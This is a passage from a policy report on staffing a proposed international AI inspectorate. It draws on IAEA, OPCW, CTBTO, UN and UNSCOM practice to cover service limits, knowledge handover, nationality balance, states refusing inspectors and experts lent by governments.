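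Other knowledge becomes more valuable with time. A declarations analyst who has followed one country for eight years may recognise a chip broker who has traded under three names. An inspector may remember that a building declared as a warehouse used to share a power line with a data centre. A lawyer who once saw a finding fail because nobody had witnessed the sealing of a hard drive will check the seals next time. Chips change every few years, but buildings, suppliers and the officials who answer questions about them often remain for much longer.

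### When each kind of limit fails

A single limit for everyone is easy to explain and leaves little room to lobby for exceptions, but it works badly for jobs with few qualified candidates and when money is short. In June 2025 the IAEA had 199 vacancies among its 1,335 regular Professional posts, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget constraints had delayed recruitment. A strict limit would keep removing people at the usual rate while the organisation could not afford to replace them.

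The founders could instead set a different limit for each job family, depending on how quickly its knowledge goes out of date. This is harder to apply when people change jobs. Under a 1993 IAEA notice, a staff member who won an unrelated post in another division started a new term of service. The staff rule that IRENA quotes prevents this by counting all continuous Professional service towards the maximum, whatever the function. The OSCE's approach seems better. Its staff below the senior grade of P-5 can spend seven years in one post and ten in the organisation, so an evaluator who had served seven years could move to declarations work, but only for three more.

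A protected share of long-term posts would keep some people for a whole career. If the head of the secretariat awards these posts to individuals, as at the IAEA, staff may spend their first five years trying to please the head, and governments may lobby for their nationals. The founders could reduce both risks by listing the long-term posts in the staff rules and having a panel fill them through open competition.

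They should also not fill all the long-term posts at once. If founders took all 30 and 8 per cent resigned each year, only two or three posts would become free annually, and later recruits, however good, would have little chance of getting one. The body could instead fill ten in year three, ten in year six and ten in year nine.

Staggering contracts is aimed at a different problem, which is that many of the first staff reach the service limit at the same time. The illustrative body hires 54 people just before its treaty starts, and about 31 of them would reach the limit together. If the body gave the 54 people first contracts of two, three or four years, the renewal decisions would be spread out, but everyone whose contract it renewed would still reach year seven together.

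The total limit has to vary too. Suppose the body divides the 54 into five groups of ten or eleven, with limits of five, six, seven, eight and nine years. Between five and seven of them would then reach their limit and leave each year for five years, and the average limit would still be seven years. Some good candidates will refuse five years when a colleague gets nine, so the body should ask for volunteers first and draw lots for the rest. Each letter of appointment should give the person's final date. The scheme fails if a later head of the secretariat extends all the short terms to match the long ones.

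A reserve of former staff can fill gaps when people leave. The OPCW (2023) advertised posts for returning inspectors with at least six years' experience in the job, who would train new inspectors as well as carry out inspections. Rehiring would suit an AI body's declarations analysts and lawyers, whose knowledge of a country or an old case is still useful after a few years away. It would suit model evaluators much less, unless they had kept up with the technology elsewhere. Those who had done so at an AI company would have a conflict of interest.

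### Yearly hires in a body with 120 posts

The comparison below applies the turnover formula used for the OPCW to a uniform limit and to limits set by job family. It uses illustrative resignation rates of 20 per cent a year for model evaluators and workload analysts, whom companies want to hire, and 8 per cent for everyone else. The limits by job family are five years for evaluators and workload analysts, seven for most other staff, and none for the three job families that depend most on institutional memory. The figures are for a body that has been hiring steadily for many years.

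| Job families | Posts | Hires a year, seven-year limit for all | Hires a year, limits by job family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluators, workload analysts | 30 | 8.0 | 9.5 (five years) |
| Data-centre and hardware-security inspectors, information security, management | 60 | 11.2 | 11.2 (seven years) |
| Declarations analysts, legal and liaison, planning and training | 30 | 5.6 | 2.4 (no limit) |
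| Total | 120 | 24.8 | 23.1 |

The total falls by fewer than two hires a year, which recruiters would hardly notice. But without a limit, about 17 of the 30 people in the last group would eventually have more than seven years' service, while nobody would under the uniform limit.

The five-year limit for evaluators and workload analysts looks like a mistake. With a seven-year limit, only about five of the 30 would be in their sixth or seventh year, because companies would already have hired most of their colleagues. Forcing those five out would add one or two recruitments a year in the specialisms that are hardest to fill, and would do little to keep the group's knowledge current. Keeping the seven-year limit for evaluators and analysts, and no limit for the 30 memory-dependent posts, reduces the total to 21.6 hires a year. The founders should choose this version unless resignations turn out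 to be much rarer than assumed.

Allowing long service in 30 posts has its own risks. An analyst who has dealt with the same officials for 15 years may become too trusting or stop questioning her own early judgements. IRENA also lists resistance to change and a sense of entitlement among the possible drawbacks of lifting a limit. The body could move long-term analysts to a different group of countries every five or six years and have them advise their successors. This would keep their knowledge available while someone new looks at the declarations.

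### Handing over the work

Roughly 22 people would leave this body each year, about eight of them because they had reached the service limit. Their departure dates would be known years ahead, so each could overlap with a successor. Three months of overlap for each would take about two person-years annually. The founders should budget for two spare posts, because otherwise the body could not hire a successor until the post was empty.

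The overlap should include real work, because people often don't mention what they know until a case reminds them of it. A departing inspector could lead a visit while her successor watches, and then watch him lead the next one. An analyst and her replacement could each review a new declaration and write down what looks odd before comparing notes.

The other 13 or 14 would resign, perhaps with only a few weeks' notice. To keep what they know, the body has to rely on case files that staff update throughout their service. The files should record doubts and reasons as well as results. If a host said that 400 missing chips were away for repair, a note reading "explanation accepted" would be of little use to a successor five years later. The successor would need the name of the repair firm, the serial numbers, who checked that the chips came back, and anything that still bothered the team. Some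 inspectors will hesitate to write down suspicions about a government, so the body needs restricted working notes separate from the report that member states see.

The OPCW requires rehired inspectors to write an assessment of each mission and discuss its lessons with individual team members. An AI inspectorate could require the same of everyone and allow a day for it after each visit. It could also run a language model on its own secure network to search old files and point to the relevant page. That would save time, but it could not recover anything nobody had written down.

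Exit interviews usually come too late, in a last week full of paperwork, and the interviewer may not know what to ask. It would be better to hold the main interview about three months before a planned departure and have the successor or a close colleague ask the questions. They could go through the departing employee's five most difficult cases, asking what she would check next and whom she would call. The body should also arrange a follow-up conversation a few months after she leaves, once the successor knows what he doesn't understand. It should take place on secure premises because the former employee will no longer have access to confidential files.

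Mentoring passes on what files and interviews miss, such as how to tell an escort who is stalling from one who has really lost the key. But it takes time from the people with the heaviest workloads. If managers do not reduce a mentor's other duties, she will probably skip the mentoring to do inspections.

### Testing whether knowledge has passed on

A simple way to test whether knowledge stays when analysts leave is to have each departing analyst write ten questions about her cases, such as why the team accepted a state's explanation in a particular year. She gives the questions and answers to someone outside her unit, and after three months her successor answers the questions using only the files. A wrong answer may mean that the analyst never recorded the fact or that the successor could not find it, and each problem has a different remedy. Counting interviews and completed files would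 show only that staff had followed the procedure.

About 22 handovers a year would give the body some 220 answers. It could draw lots to decide which successors get extra time with a mentor, then compare their scores with the others'. Because some people are better at searching files, it would probably need two or three years of results before trusting the difference.

A harder test would use old inspections that found a problem. Staff would remove the finding from the file and give the remaining photographs, logs and declarations to a group of newcomers and a group of experienced inspectors, none of whom had worked on the case. If the experienced group finds the problem much more often, the files do not capture the experienced inspectors' judgement, and the body has a reason to lengthen mentoring or add long-term posts. If both groups do equally well, the body could manage with fewer than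 30 long-term posts.

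## Balancing staff by nationality

Good files and long service keep knowledge inside an inspectorate, but governments also care whose citizens hold that knowledge. They want findings that nobody can dismiss as biased, and they want some of their own citizens to know how the inspectorate works. Staff learn how it chooses sites and which sensors it considers unreliable. They all promise confidentiality, but a government with no citizens on the staff may suspect that its rivals learn this anyway.

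Fairness is the third motive and the one governments mention most in public. In a statement to the OPCW, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed wider recruitment among the rights and interests of developing countries. India's *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2025) calls wider recruitment essential to the OPCW's "universal and inclusive character" and offers to help train candidates from other states.

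These motives call for different kinds of balance. Fairness requires balance across the whole staff, while trust in a finding depends on the four or five people who visited the site. A secretariat can therefore employ citizens of 60 countries and still send a team that its host has reason to distrust.

### The UN's desirable ranges

The UN Secretariat has the best-known method for sharing posts. It gives each member state a "desirable range", the number of its citizens who should hold posts that count towards geographical balance. Under weights that the General Assembly adopted in 1987, 40 per cent of these posts are divided equally among members, 55 per cent follow contributions to the budget and 5 per cent follow population. For an organisation with *N* posts and *M* members, the midpoint of a state's range is

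posts = *N* × (0.40/*M* + 0.55*b* + 0.05*p*)

where *b* is the state's share of the budget and *p* its share of the members' total population.

In the illustrative AI body with 120 posts and 60 members, the three parts contain 48, 66 and 6 posts. The 48 posts are divided equally, so each state gets 0.8 of a post for being a member. The rest of its share depends mostly on how much it pays.

| Illustrative state | Share of budget | Share of population | Posts for membership | Posts for budget | Posts for population | Midpoint |
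|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer | 22% | 4% | 0.8 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| Second-largest payer | 20% | 17% | 0.8 | 13.2 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Mid-sized payer | 3% | 1% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Small state | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The formula works badly in a body this small. If the range extended 15 per cent either side of the midpoint, the small state's range would run from about 0.7 to 0.96. That contains no whole number, so the state would be unrepresented with no staff and overrepresented with one. The UN's 1987 rules avoid this by extending every range at least 4.8 posts in each direction. But in a body with 120 posts, any state paying less than about 6 per cent of the budget could then have no staff and still be within its range.

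The weights are a political choice. If membership counted for 70 per cent and the budget for 25 per cent, the largest payer's midpoint would fall from 15.6 posts to 8.2, and the small state's would rise to 1.4. A government that pays a fifth of the costs would probably resist such a cut, and an interim body needs to keep its largest payers.

The formula also does not account for staff roles. The largest payer could supply all 12 model evaluators and still be slightly below its midpoint, which other governments would be unlikely to consider balanced.

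The UN has used desirable ranges for decades, but its own staff are still not balanced by nationality. At the end of 2023, 21 of its 193 members had nobody in the posts covered by the ranges and 39 had too few, according to the United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reform for the period 2023–2024* (2024). Two years earlier the figures were 21 and 36. The measured balance improved when the General Assembly expanded the system from 3,813 posts to 5,102, effective January 2024. This improvement appears to come largely from the new way of counting, because the UN calculated it for the same date, the end of 2023.

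The United Nations found that people from well-represented countries apply more often and are more likely to succeed in the final selection. It attributed this partly to outdated job descriptions, too much reliance on years of experience and degrees, and an interview method that unintentionally worked against geographical balance. A shortage of money had also restricted hiring. Advertising in more countries would address only the number of applications.

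### Who works at the OPCW

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention calls for due regard to geography in recruitment but sets no national shares. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Composition of the Technical Secretariat* (2022) lists 392 staff on fixed-term contracts in February 2022. They came from 74 countries, so 119 of the 193 member states had no citizen among them. The Netherlands had 67, by far the most, but 54 of those were General Service staff, who are mostly local hires. Almost two years later, governments agreed on a plan to change the geographical balance.

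The 231 Professional staff and directors are a better guide to international recruitment. The table compares how many came from each of five countries with the midpoints that the UN's 1987 weights would give, calculated from approximate shares of the UN budget and world population at the time.

| Country | Professional staff and directors, 2022 | Midpoint under the UN's 1987 weights |
|---|---|---|
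| United States | 17 | 29 |
| India | 16 | 4 |
| China | 10 | 22 |
| Zimbabwe | 8 | 0.5 |
| Japan | 2 | 11 |

The OPCW is therefore much less favourable to its largest contributors than the UN formula would be. India has a large chemical industry and many qualified engineers, who may find an international salary more attractive than Swiss or Japanese engineers would. Zimbabwe's eight staff members are harder to explain. Former colleagues may have told people at home about vacancies, but the figures cannot show that. An AI body that recruited purely on merit and interest might also end up with an unexpected mix of nationalities.

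Among inspectors and other Professional staff in the Inspectorate, the regional distribution looked like this:

| Regional group | Professional staff in the Inspectorate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 34 | 39% |
| Asia | 22 | 25% |
| Africa | 12 | 14% |
| Eastern Europe | 12 | 14% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 9% |

Regional totals can hide how few countries the staff come from. Seven of the 12 Africans were Zimbabwean, and six of the eight Latin Americans were Brazilian. Hiring another Zimbabwean inspector would count as progress towards a target for Africa, although most of Africa's 52 member states had nobody in the secretariat.

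Africa's share of Professional posts had changed little in 12 years. Percentages in OPCW (2010) imply that the OPCW had about 326 Professional staff in February 2010, of whom 36, or 11 per cent, were African. By 2022 about 29 of the 231 Professional staff, or 13 per cent, were African. The number of Africans fell despite their slightly larger share because there were fewer posts overall. This helps to explain why some states objected so strongly to rehiring former staff.

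### The 2023 Action Plan

Delegates at the 2023 conference that reviewed the Convention reached or nearly reached consensus that the OPCW should recruit more widely, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Executive Council then set up a working group that July. The OPCW's *Establishment of a Working Group on Geographical Representation* (2023) gave the group the task of finding ways to attract a wider range of candidates, and created a trust fund for junior posts, internships and fellowships.

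Ambassador Jaime Moscoso Valenzuela of Chile chaired the OPCW's working group on geographical representation, which met five times between 4 October and 9 November. Canada and Iran were contact points for their regions, while Ghana and Bosnia and Herzegovina coordinated two others. In the *Report by the Chairperson of the Working Group on Geographical Representation* (2023), Moscoso said he had kept strictly to the merit rule and avoided measures that would interfere considerably with the secretariat's work. These limits ruled out the more forceful options from the start.

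The OPCW's *Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2023), which the Conference of the States Parties adopted on 30 November, contains no quota. It tries to improve each stage of recruitment instead:

| Stage | What the plan proposes |
|---|---|
| Before a vacancy | Outreach in under-represented regions; funds for fellows and junior staff; internship pay up by 20 per cent |
| Advertising | A longer deadline, and a notice to governments, if any region supplies under 15 per cent of candidates |
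| Selection | Panel members from different regions, trained to consider geography |
| Interview | Preparation material for every candidate and feedback for everyone interviewed |
| Appointment | Information on geography in the file that goes to the person who decides |

The interview measures are promising because they target the final stage, where the UN found that candidates from under-represented countries did worse. A chemical engineer from a country with no former OPCW staff has nobody to tell her what a competency-based interview is like. Giving everyone the same material costs little and doesn't lower the standard.

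The 15 per cent rule may cause delays. The OPCW has five regional groups, so if 40 people apply, each region has to supply at least six of them to avoid an extension. Few vacancies in a narrow specialty will meet that condition. An AI body that copied the rule should limit each vacancy to one extension of perhaps two weeks, because good machine-learning engineers may accept other jobs while they wait.

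In March 2024 the Council approved a framework, a programme of work and a way of monitoring results (OPCW, *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation*, 2024). The OPCW (2025) reported that human resources staff took part in seven recruitment events in 2024 in regions with few nationals in the secretariat.

Published accounts of the first two years describe such activities but include little about who got jobs. At the November 2025 Conference, governments noted a yearly progress report on the plan, and only Bangladesh and India spoke about it under that item (OPCW, 2025). The UK government's general statement, *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*, praised the OPCW's work to increase geographical representation, but China was still calling for the plan to be implemented.

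The totals are unlikely to change much in two years. If one-seventh of the 231 posts became vacant each year, and Africans filled a fifth of the vacancies from the first day, their share would rise from 13 per cent to between 14 and 15 per cent in that time. The shares of applicants, shortlisted candidates and new appointees from each region would show sooner whether the plan was working, and at which stage people were dropping out.

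Governments compete separately for the post of Director-General, which matters because the Director-General appoints all Professional staff. Eleven governments nominated candidates in 2025, according to the OPCW. Four of the candidates were African, four Eastern European and two Latin American. Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland, the only Western candidate, won the post.

### When a state refuses an inspector

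Governments can influence who inspects them even if they have no say in hiring. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the secretariat sends every member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. A state can refuse anyone on the list within 30 days of acknowledging it, without giving a reason. The refusal applies only to inspections in that state.

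A state may also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later, with effect after 30 days. But once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone named on that team, so a government cannot wait to see who is coming and then remove the best chemist. If refusals leave too few inspectors for the work, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council.

The IAEA needs each state's consent too. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the agency proposes an inspector and has to propose someone else if the state objects, then or later. Repeated refusals that impede inspections can go to the agency's Board of Governors. A state that has accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is treated as having agreed to an inspector unless it objects within three months.

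A state can do serious damage within these rules, as Iran did in 2023. On 16 September, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, announced that Iran had withdrawn the designation of several experienced inspectors, soon after withdrawing that of another. He said Iran had effectively removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors designated for the country, including people with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. Iran's foreign ministry presented the decision as a response to political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

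Grossi acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed this, but he condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. Other inspectors continued the work, but if a group loses a third of its members and the workload stays the same, each remaining member has to do 50% more, and newcomers cannot replace the lost experience. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to the Fordow enrichment plant had found that Iran had changed the connections between two sets of centrifuges without declaring it. An inspector has to know such plants well to notice a change like that. In November 2024, Iran said it would consider accepting another four experienced inspectors, but it did not accept them.

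A state can also keep an inspector out by refusing a visa, without using the designation rules. Syria refused one to the lead technical expert on the OPCW team that was checking its chemical weapons declaration, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. It did not issue visas to the whole team until October 2023, after two and a half years of delays, and talks in Damascus resumed the following month.

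An AI inspectorate will have to let states refuse individual inspectors, because no government will let a person it believes to be a spy into a data centre that handles state secrets. The founders could limit the number of refusals, for example by letting each state exclude up to four of the body's 40 inspectors at any one time without explanation, as long as enough people remained in each specialism. Further refusals would need reasons and a vote of the governing council. The treaty should also treat a visa delayed by more than 30 days as a refusal. Under these rules, Iran would have used up its allowance quickly, and the dispute would have reached the council before the agency lost a third of its core group of inspectors.

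### Where the AI experts are

Chemical engineers live wherever there are chemical plants, but leading AI researchers are concentrated in two countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. In 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Three years earlier, 11 per cent had worked in China, so the share may well be higher now. Counting conference papers also leaves out many of the engineers who run large training jobs.

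Nationality rules could also exclude experts on advanced chips. American companies design most of the leading AI processors, a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the finished chips. Taiwan is not a UN member and has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an AI treaty were open only to UN members and its inspectorate hired only their citizens, it could not employ the Taiwanese engineers who know these factories best. A clause admitting experts from any territory with declared sites would let the inspectorate hire them, but China might refuse to sign a treaty that contained it.

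Nationality is also a poor guide to a person's knowledge or loyalties. A machine-learning engineer with a Chinese passport who studied in California and worked for an American AI company for ten years would count as Chinese in any table of staff by nationality. The US government might object to her because she is a Chinese citizen, while the Chinese government might suspect her of being too close to her former employer.

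Export controls make such cases harder. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Showing chip-design files to a Chinese inspector in California might therefore require an export licence, even though the treaty gave her the right to see them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted its own citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, so an American inspector visiting a Chinese factory would want legal assurance before answering technical questions. The treaty should require members to exempt designated inspectors on official duty from these controls, and governments should change their laws before the first inspection.

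The US government investigated the loyalty of Americans working for the UN from 1953 until 1986, when a federal court ruled the scheme unconstitutional. If an AI body relied on governments to clear its staff, each government could block its own critics, and employees would know that keeping their jobs depended on officials at home. The body should do its own security vetting, and governments could submit evidence about a candidate but not make the decision.

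Even with fair vetting, mutual suspicion could leave the body with the wrong mix of nationalities. Suppose 70 of the 150 data centres in the illustrative treaty are in the United States, 40 in China and 40 elsewhere. Each centre needs 24 inspector-days a year, including its share of follow-up and challenge visits. No inspector works in her own country, and the United States and China refuse each other's citizens. Third-country inspectors then have to cover all 110 American and Chinese sites, which takes 2,640 inspector-days a year.

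If 18 of the 40 inspectors are American or Chinese, the other 22 can provide only 1,980 days at sites in the United States and China, which is 660 too few. The American and Chinese inspectors, meanwhile, have 660 more days than the sites elsewhere need. If only ten inspectors come from the two countries, the remaining 30 have 2,700 days and can do the work. The UN formula, applied to the 40 inspectors alone, would give two states paying 22 and 20 per cent of the budget about ten posts in total, so having about ten inspectors from the two countries would serve both national balance and access to sites.

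The situation is different for the 30 workload analysts and model evaluators, who do much of their work at headquarters. Recruiting on reputation alone would probably fill most of those posts with people trained or employed in the United States and China. If other governments saw only Americans and Chinese judging whether a model complied, they might conclude that the two powers were jointly running the inspectorate.

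### Quotas, training posts and mixed teams

The UN has already set a nationality quota for AI experts, although these experts are advisers. The General Assembly's rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI allow no more than two of its 40 members to share a nationality or affiliation, and ask for balance between regions and between men and women. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity.

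That limit is 5 per cent of the panel. In an inspectorate with 120 posts, it would allow six people from any one country, far fewer than the 15.6 posts that the UN's staffing formula would give the largest contributor. A scientific panel can work with such a low limit because its members keep their other jobs. An inspectorate has to find people willing to move and work full time, and turning away a good candidate to stay within the limit could leave a post empty for months. The limit on affiliation is still worth copying, since five evaluators from one AI company could be a greater problem than five from one country.

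A ceiling on each nationality restricts recruiters much less than a minimum number of posts for each state. Guaranteeing one post to each of the 60 members would reserve half of the 120 posts, whereas a ceiling excludes only citizens of the few countries that have reached it. The AI body could let no country hold more than a quarter of the posts in any job family. Three of the 12 model evaluators could then be American and three Chinese, leaving six for Britain, Canada, France, India, South Korea and others. Recruiters could treat the ceiling as a target for the first two years, when they would be hiring only a few evaluators, and as a rule after that. Staff lent and paid for by governments should count towards the ceiling, because rich states can lend far more of them.

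Training posts can slowly produce qualified candidates from countries with few AI specialists, which ceilings can't do. Ten two-year places would produce five trained people a year, and if three of them won posts in open competition, they would fill about one in seven of the body's roughly 22 yearly vacancies. Trainees would do best in declarations work and data-centre inspection, because almost every country has network engineers, while people who have run very large training jobs have usually worked for one of a few companies. The body or a common fund should pay the trainees. If governments paid, the places would go to states that could afford them, and those states usually have nationals on the staff already.

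The mix of nationalities on an inspection team affects trust most directly, and the founders could regulate it without reserving any posts. The test-ban treaty bars citizens of the requesting state and of the inspected state from joining the team. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to challenge inspections and require at least three nationalities on every team of four. These rules would give schedulers less freedom, and a team might sometimes have to include the second-best specialist available.

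At headquarters the body could go further and pair people from rival states. An American and a Chinese analyst could each examine the same workload logs and write up their conclusions separately before comparing them. If they agreed that a declared inference cluster had been training a model, neither government could easily dismiss the finding as the other's invention. If they disagreed, a third analyst would have to find out whether the data were ambiguous or one of the first two had been protecting somebody.

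## Borrowing experts from governments and national laboratories

An inspectorate that cannot find or afford a specialist can ask a government to lend one. The IAEA has done this for decades with what it calls cost-free experts, whom a member state pays for. A loan can bring in rare skills without a permanent post, but it also makes the duty to take no outside instructions harder to keep, because the expert may expect to go back to the government that sent her.

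### How a cost-free expert reaches the IAEA

When the IAEA's regular budget can't cover another specialist, such as someone to write software that reviews surveillance footage from nuclear plants, the agency can ask governments to pay for one. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists analytical tools that use machine learning among the 17 capabilities for which the safeguards department most needs outside help.

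The IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), a leaflet for member states, describes the next steps. The letter contains a job description and a rough cost estimate. An interested government runs its own search and proposes at least three qualified candidates, who then apply through the IAEA's online system. The agency checks which candidates are eligible, interviews them, and tells the government the result, so it makes the choice but only from people the government has proposed.

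The government then sends a formal pledge and the money, and the IAEA cannot offer the candidate a job until the money arrives. A government can also start the process by offering to fund an expert for a particular programme. The agency must first confirm that it needs one, because otherwise donors could steer its work by paying for whatever interested them.

The process differs a little between the three kinds of cost-free expert:

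| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The donor funds the IAEA, which pays the expert | The donor pays the expert directly | The donor and the IAEA share the cost |
| Legal position | Under the IAEA's staff rules | On a special service agreement | On a special service agreement |
| First term | One to two years | Up to two years | Up to two years |
| Longest service | Seven years, including other IAEA jobs | Three years | Three years |
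| Access to confidential safeguards information | Possible | No | No |

Type C is for experts from developing countries whose currencies are hard to exchange.

The last row matters most for an inspectorate. Someone whose salary comes directly from a ministry can write software or design a training course, but may not read information another state has given the inspectors. The IAEA bases this restriction on the rules in its safeguards agreements that protect states' information. Paying a type A expert through the agency leaves the source of the money unchanged, but it puts her under the Director General's authority and under staff rules that forbid her to seek or accept instructions from any government.

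Type A experts are graded P-3 to P-5 and need at least five, seven or ten years of relevant experience, depending on the grade. They may not manage or supervise anyone, represent the agency, formulate policy or make decisions. For example, a software specialist can write a program that flags a suspicious image, but someone else has to decide what the image means.

A serious weakness of these rules is that a type A contract can continue only if the donor agrees, even when the expert has done well and the agency still needs her. A government that disliked her work could decline to fund another year, and the leaflet doesn't require it to give a reason. An expert who wants to stay in Vienna therefore has a motive to keep her government happy, even if she has promised not to take instructions from it.

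### The American programme at Brookhaven

The United States set up its support programme for IAEA safeguards in 1977. The International Safeguards Project Office at Brookhaven National Laboratory runs it from day to day with five scientific, technical and administrative staff. The office also has a liaison office attached to the US mission in Vienna. An interagency committee in Washington, the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support (SSTS), decides what to fund. The Department of Energy chairs the committee, and the State Department, the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have one vote each, according to the SSTS. The State Department sends the money for experts directly to the IAEA.

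The committee's rules are in the SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017). The IAEA submits a task proposal that describes the work. Once the committee approves it, the Brookhaven office sends it to coordinators at the US national laboratories and to contacts in the private sector, and advertises the position online. The office tries to find at least three candidates, who normally have to be US citizens. According to the rules, this process can take a long time.

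The first assignment lasts two years. The committee can extend it by one or two years at a time, up to a normal limit of five years, stricter than the IAEA's seven. Junior Professional Officers, who are between 18 and 32 when they apply, normally serve no more than two years, though they may later apply to become cost-free experts.

The committee prefers to lend people for new subjects and one-off projects. It considers the IAEA responsible for finding its own staff for essential, routine and long-term work. However, the same rules list helping the agency "cope with budget constraints" among the purposes of the loans. The two aims conflict whenever money is short, because an organisation is then most tempted to use borrowed people for its routine work, which the lender can interrupt by ending a loan.

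American cost-free experts may take part in safeguards inspections, but they may not act as inspectors. This distinction is sensible for rare technical skills, because a specialist in a new detector can advise on a measurement during an inspection while an inspector on the regular payroll remains responsible for the result.

An IAEA official writes a work plan at the start of each assignment and sends it to Brookhaven, and the safeguards department then sends Brookhaven quarterly reports on the task. The government that pays is entitled to know whether the work is on schedule, but it hears this from the agency, so the expert doesn't need to report to it herself. Informal conversations are harder to control, particularly with an American liaison office in the same city.

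The rules do not guarantee that experts can return to their old jobs, so their return depends on their employers. An AI inspectorate should ask employers for a written guarantee before a loan begins. A chip engineer has less to fear from an unwelcome finding if she knows that her laboratory must take her back at the same grade, whatever she finds.

The loans are part of a larger subsidy. In 2022 the US programme gave the IAEA $31 million in cash and in kind for more than 100 requests, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That is an average of at most about $310,000 a request, though not all the requests were for experts. The United States also paid $105 million towards the agency's regular budget of about $418 million. The support programme added roughly 30 per cent to the US contribution, and the US government could choose what to spend it on.

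### How far the IAEA depends on its lenders

Twenty-three states and the European Commission run programmes to support IAEA safeguards. In the year to June 2025 they contributed to 281 tasks in 28 technical areas, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The states include China, Russia, Brazil and the United States, so the system works across political divides. But the 23 states are only about an eighth of the agency's 180 members, and South Africa is the only African state among them.

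Governments can also withdraw their support when they like. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*, a page that invites more governments to join, lists "no annual commitments" among the benefits. Yet the head of the safeguards department wrote in January 2026 that sustained and predictable support was imperative. The department is now asking donors to make longer commitments to particular areas, such as training and laboratories.

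The agency protects its core work from this uncertainty by paying for inspections from the regular budget. It also has a policy against paying inspectors' salaries with donated money, according to WTTL, a trade newsletter that summarised the GAO's findings. Because member states have held the regular budget flat after inflation, the agency cannot hire more inspectors even when a rich government would gladly pay for them. An AI inspectorate would face the same choice if its workload grew faster than its budget. It should accept having fewer inspectors, as the IAEA does, so that nobody can say the United States or China pays their salaries.

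Loans are much less risky when experts work on methods. The IAEA recently needed to estimate how quickly a state could make nuclear material for a weapon in secret. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission, including Americans and Russians, helped it define a model undeclared facility, with standard processing times and a list of the equipment and knowledge required. The agency uses such estimates to decide which routes to a weapon deserve the most attention.

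An AI body could borrow experts in the same way to define a hypothetical secret data centre. They would estimate how long a state would need to build it, how much power and cooling it would use, and which purchases would reveal it. They would not need to see a real declaration, and drawing them from rival countries would make it harder for one government to bias the estimates.

Governments can lend laboratories as well as people. The IAEA sends samples to a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission, and runs comparison exercises to check their work. An AI inspectorate will need to examine chips for tampering, which requires expensive microscopes and staff. It could send chips from the same batch to laboratories in two rival countries without saying where the chips came from, and pay for a third examination if the results differed. This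 would suit a small body better than borrowing the laboratories' staff, because no outsider would enter its offices.

The IAEA also borrows junior staff. It reported that sixteen states, none of them in Africa or Latin America, have arrangements to send Junior Professional Officers, and that governments funded 57 officers in the two years to June 2025. Not all of them served at the same time, so at any one time they equalled at most 5 per cent of the number of regular Professional staff.

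These loans can distort the figures on nationality, because the agency's statistics on staff by country count only people paid from the regular budget. By that measure, North America was 31 people short of its share in 2025. The count left out cost-free experts and junior officers from the United States and Canada, so the true shortfall was smaller, though the report does not show by how much.

A newer programme, TechTrack, does not tie a post's funding to the nationality of the person who fills it. The safeguards department is seeking donations for up to 20 junior posts under the programme, and people of more than 100 nationalities have applied. An AI body could raise money for its trainees in the same way.

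The CTBTO also accepts cost-free experts and Junior Professional Officers, and most of its surrogate inspectors are on a kind of loan. Loans suit a preparatory commission in some ways, because much of its early work consists of finite projects, such as designing a sensor network or writing a manual. But the CTBTO has been a preparatory commission for thirty years, and it needs people to maintain what the first experts built.

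### The inspectors in Iraq

The strongest warning about borrowed staff comes from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had to start within weeks and had no regular budget. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries.

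UNSCOM borrowed experts partly because of money, but also because few people knew how to recognise a biological weapons plant or dismantle a missile warhead, and most of those who did worked for defence ministries and military laboratories. UNSCOM also needed intelligence, because Iraq was hiding evidence. The United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance plane on its behalf, and several governments told it where to look. By 1995 its inspectors had gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit to an offensive biological weapons programme.

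In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM had itself intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. The services that protected Saddam also guarded the weapons secrets, so information that helped inspectors could also help a foreign air force. Richard Butler, who then headed UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other governments had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

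By then UNSCOM no longer existed. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them return. Iraq had obstructed inspections for years, but the spying reports contributed by giving its government an argument that other states found hard to dismiss. Neither UNSCOM nor its successor had inspectors in Iraq for almost four years.

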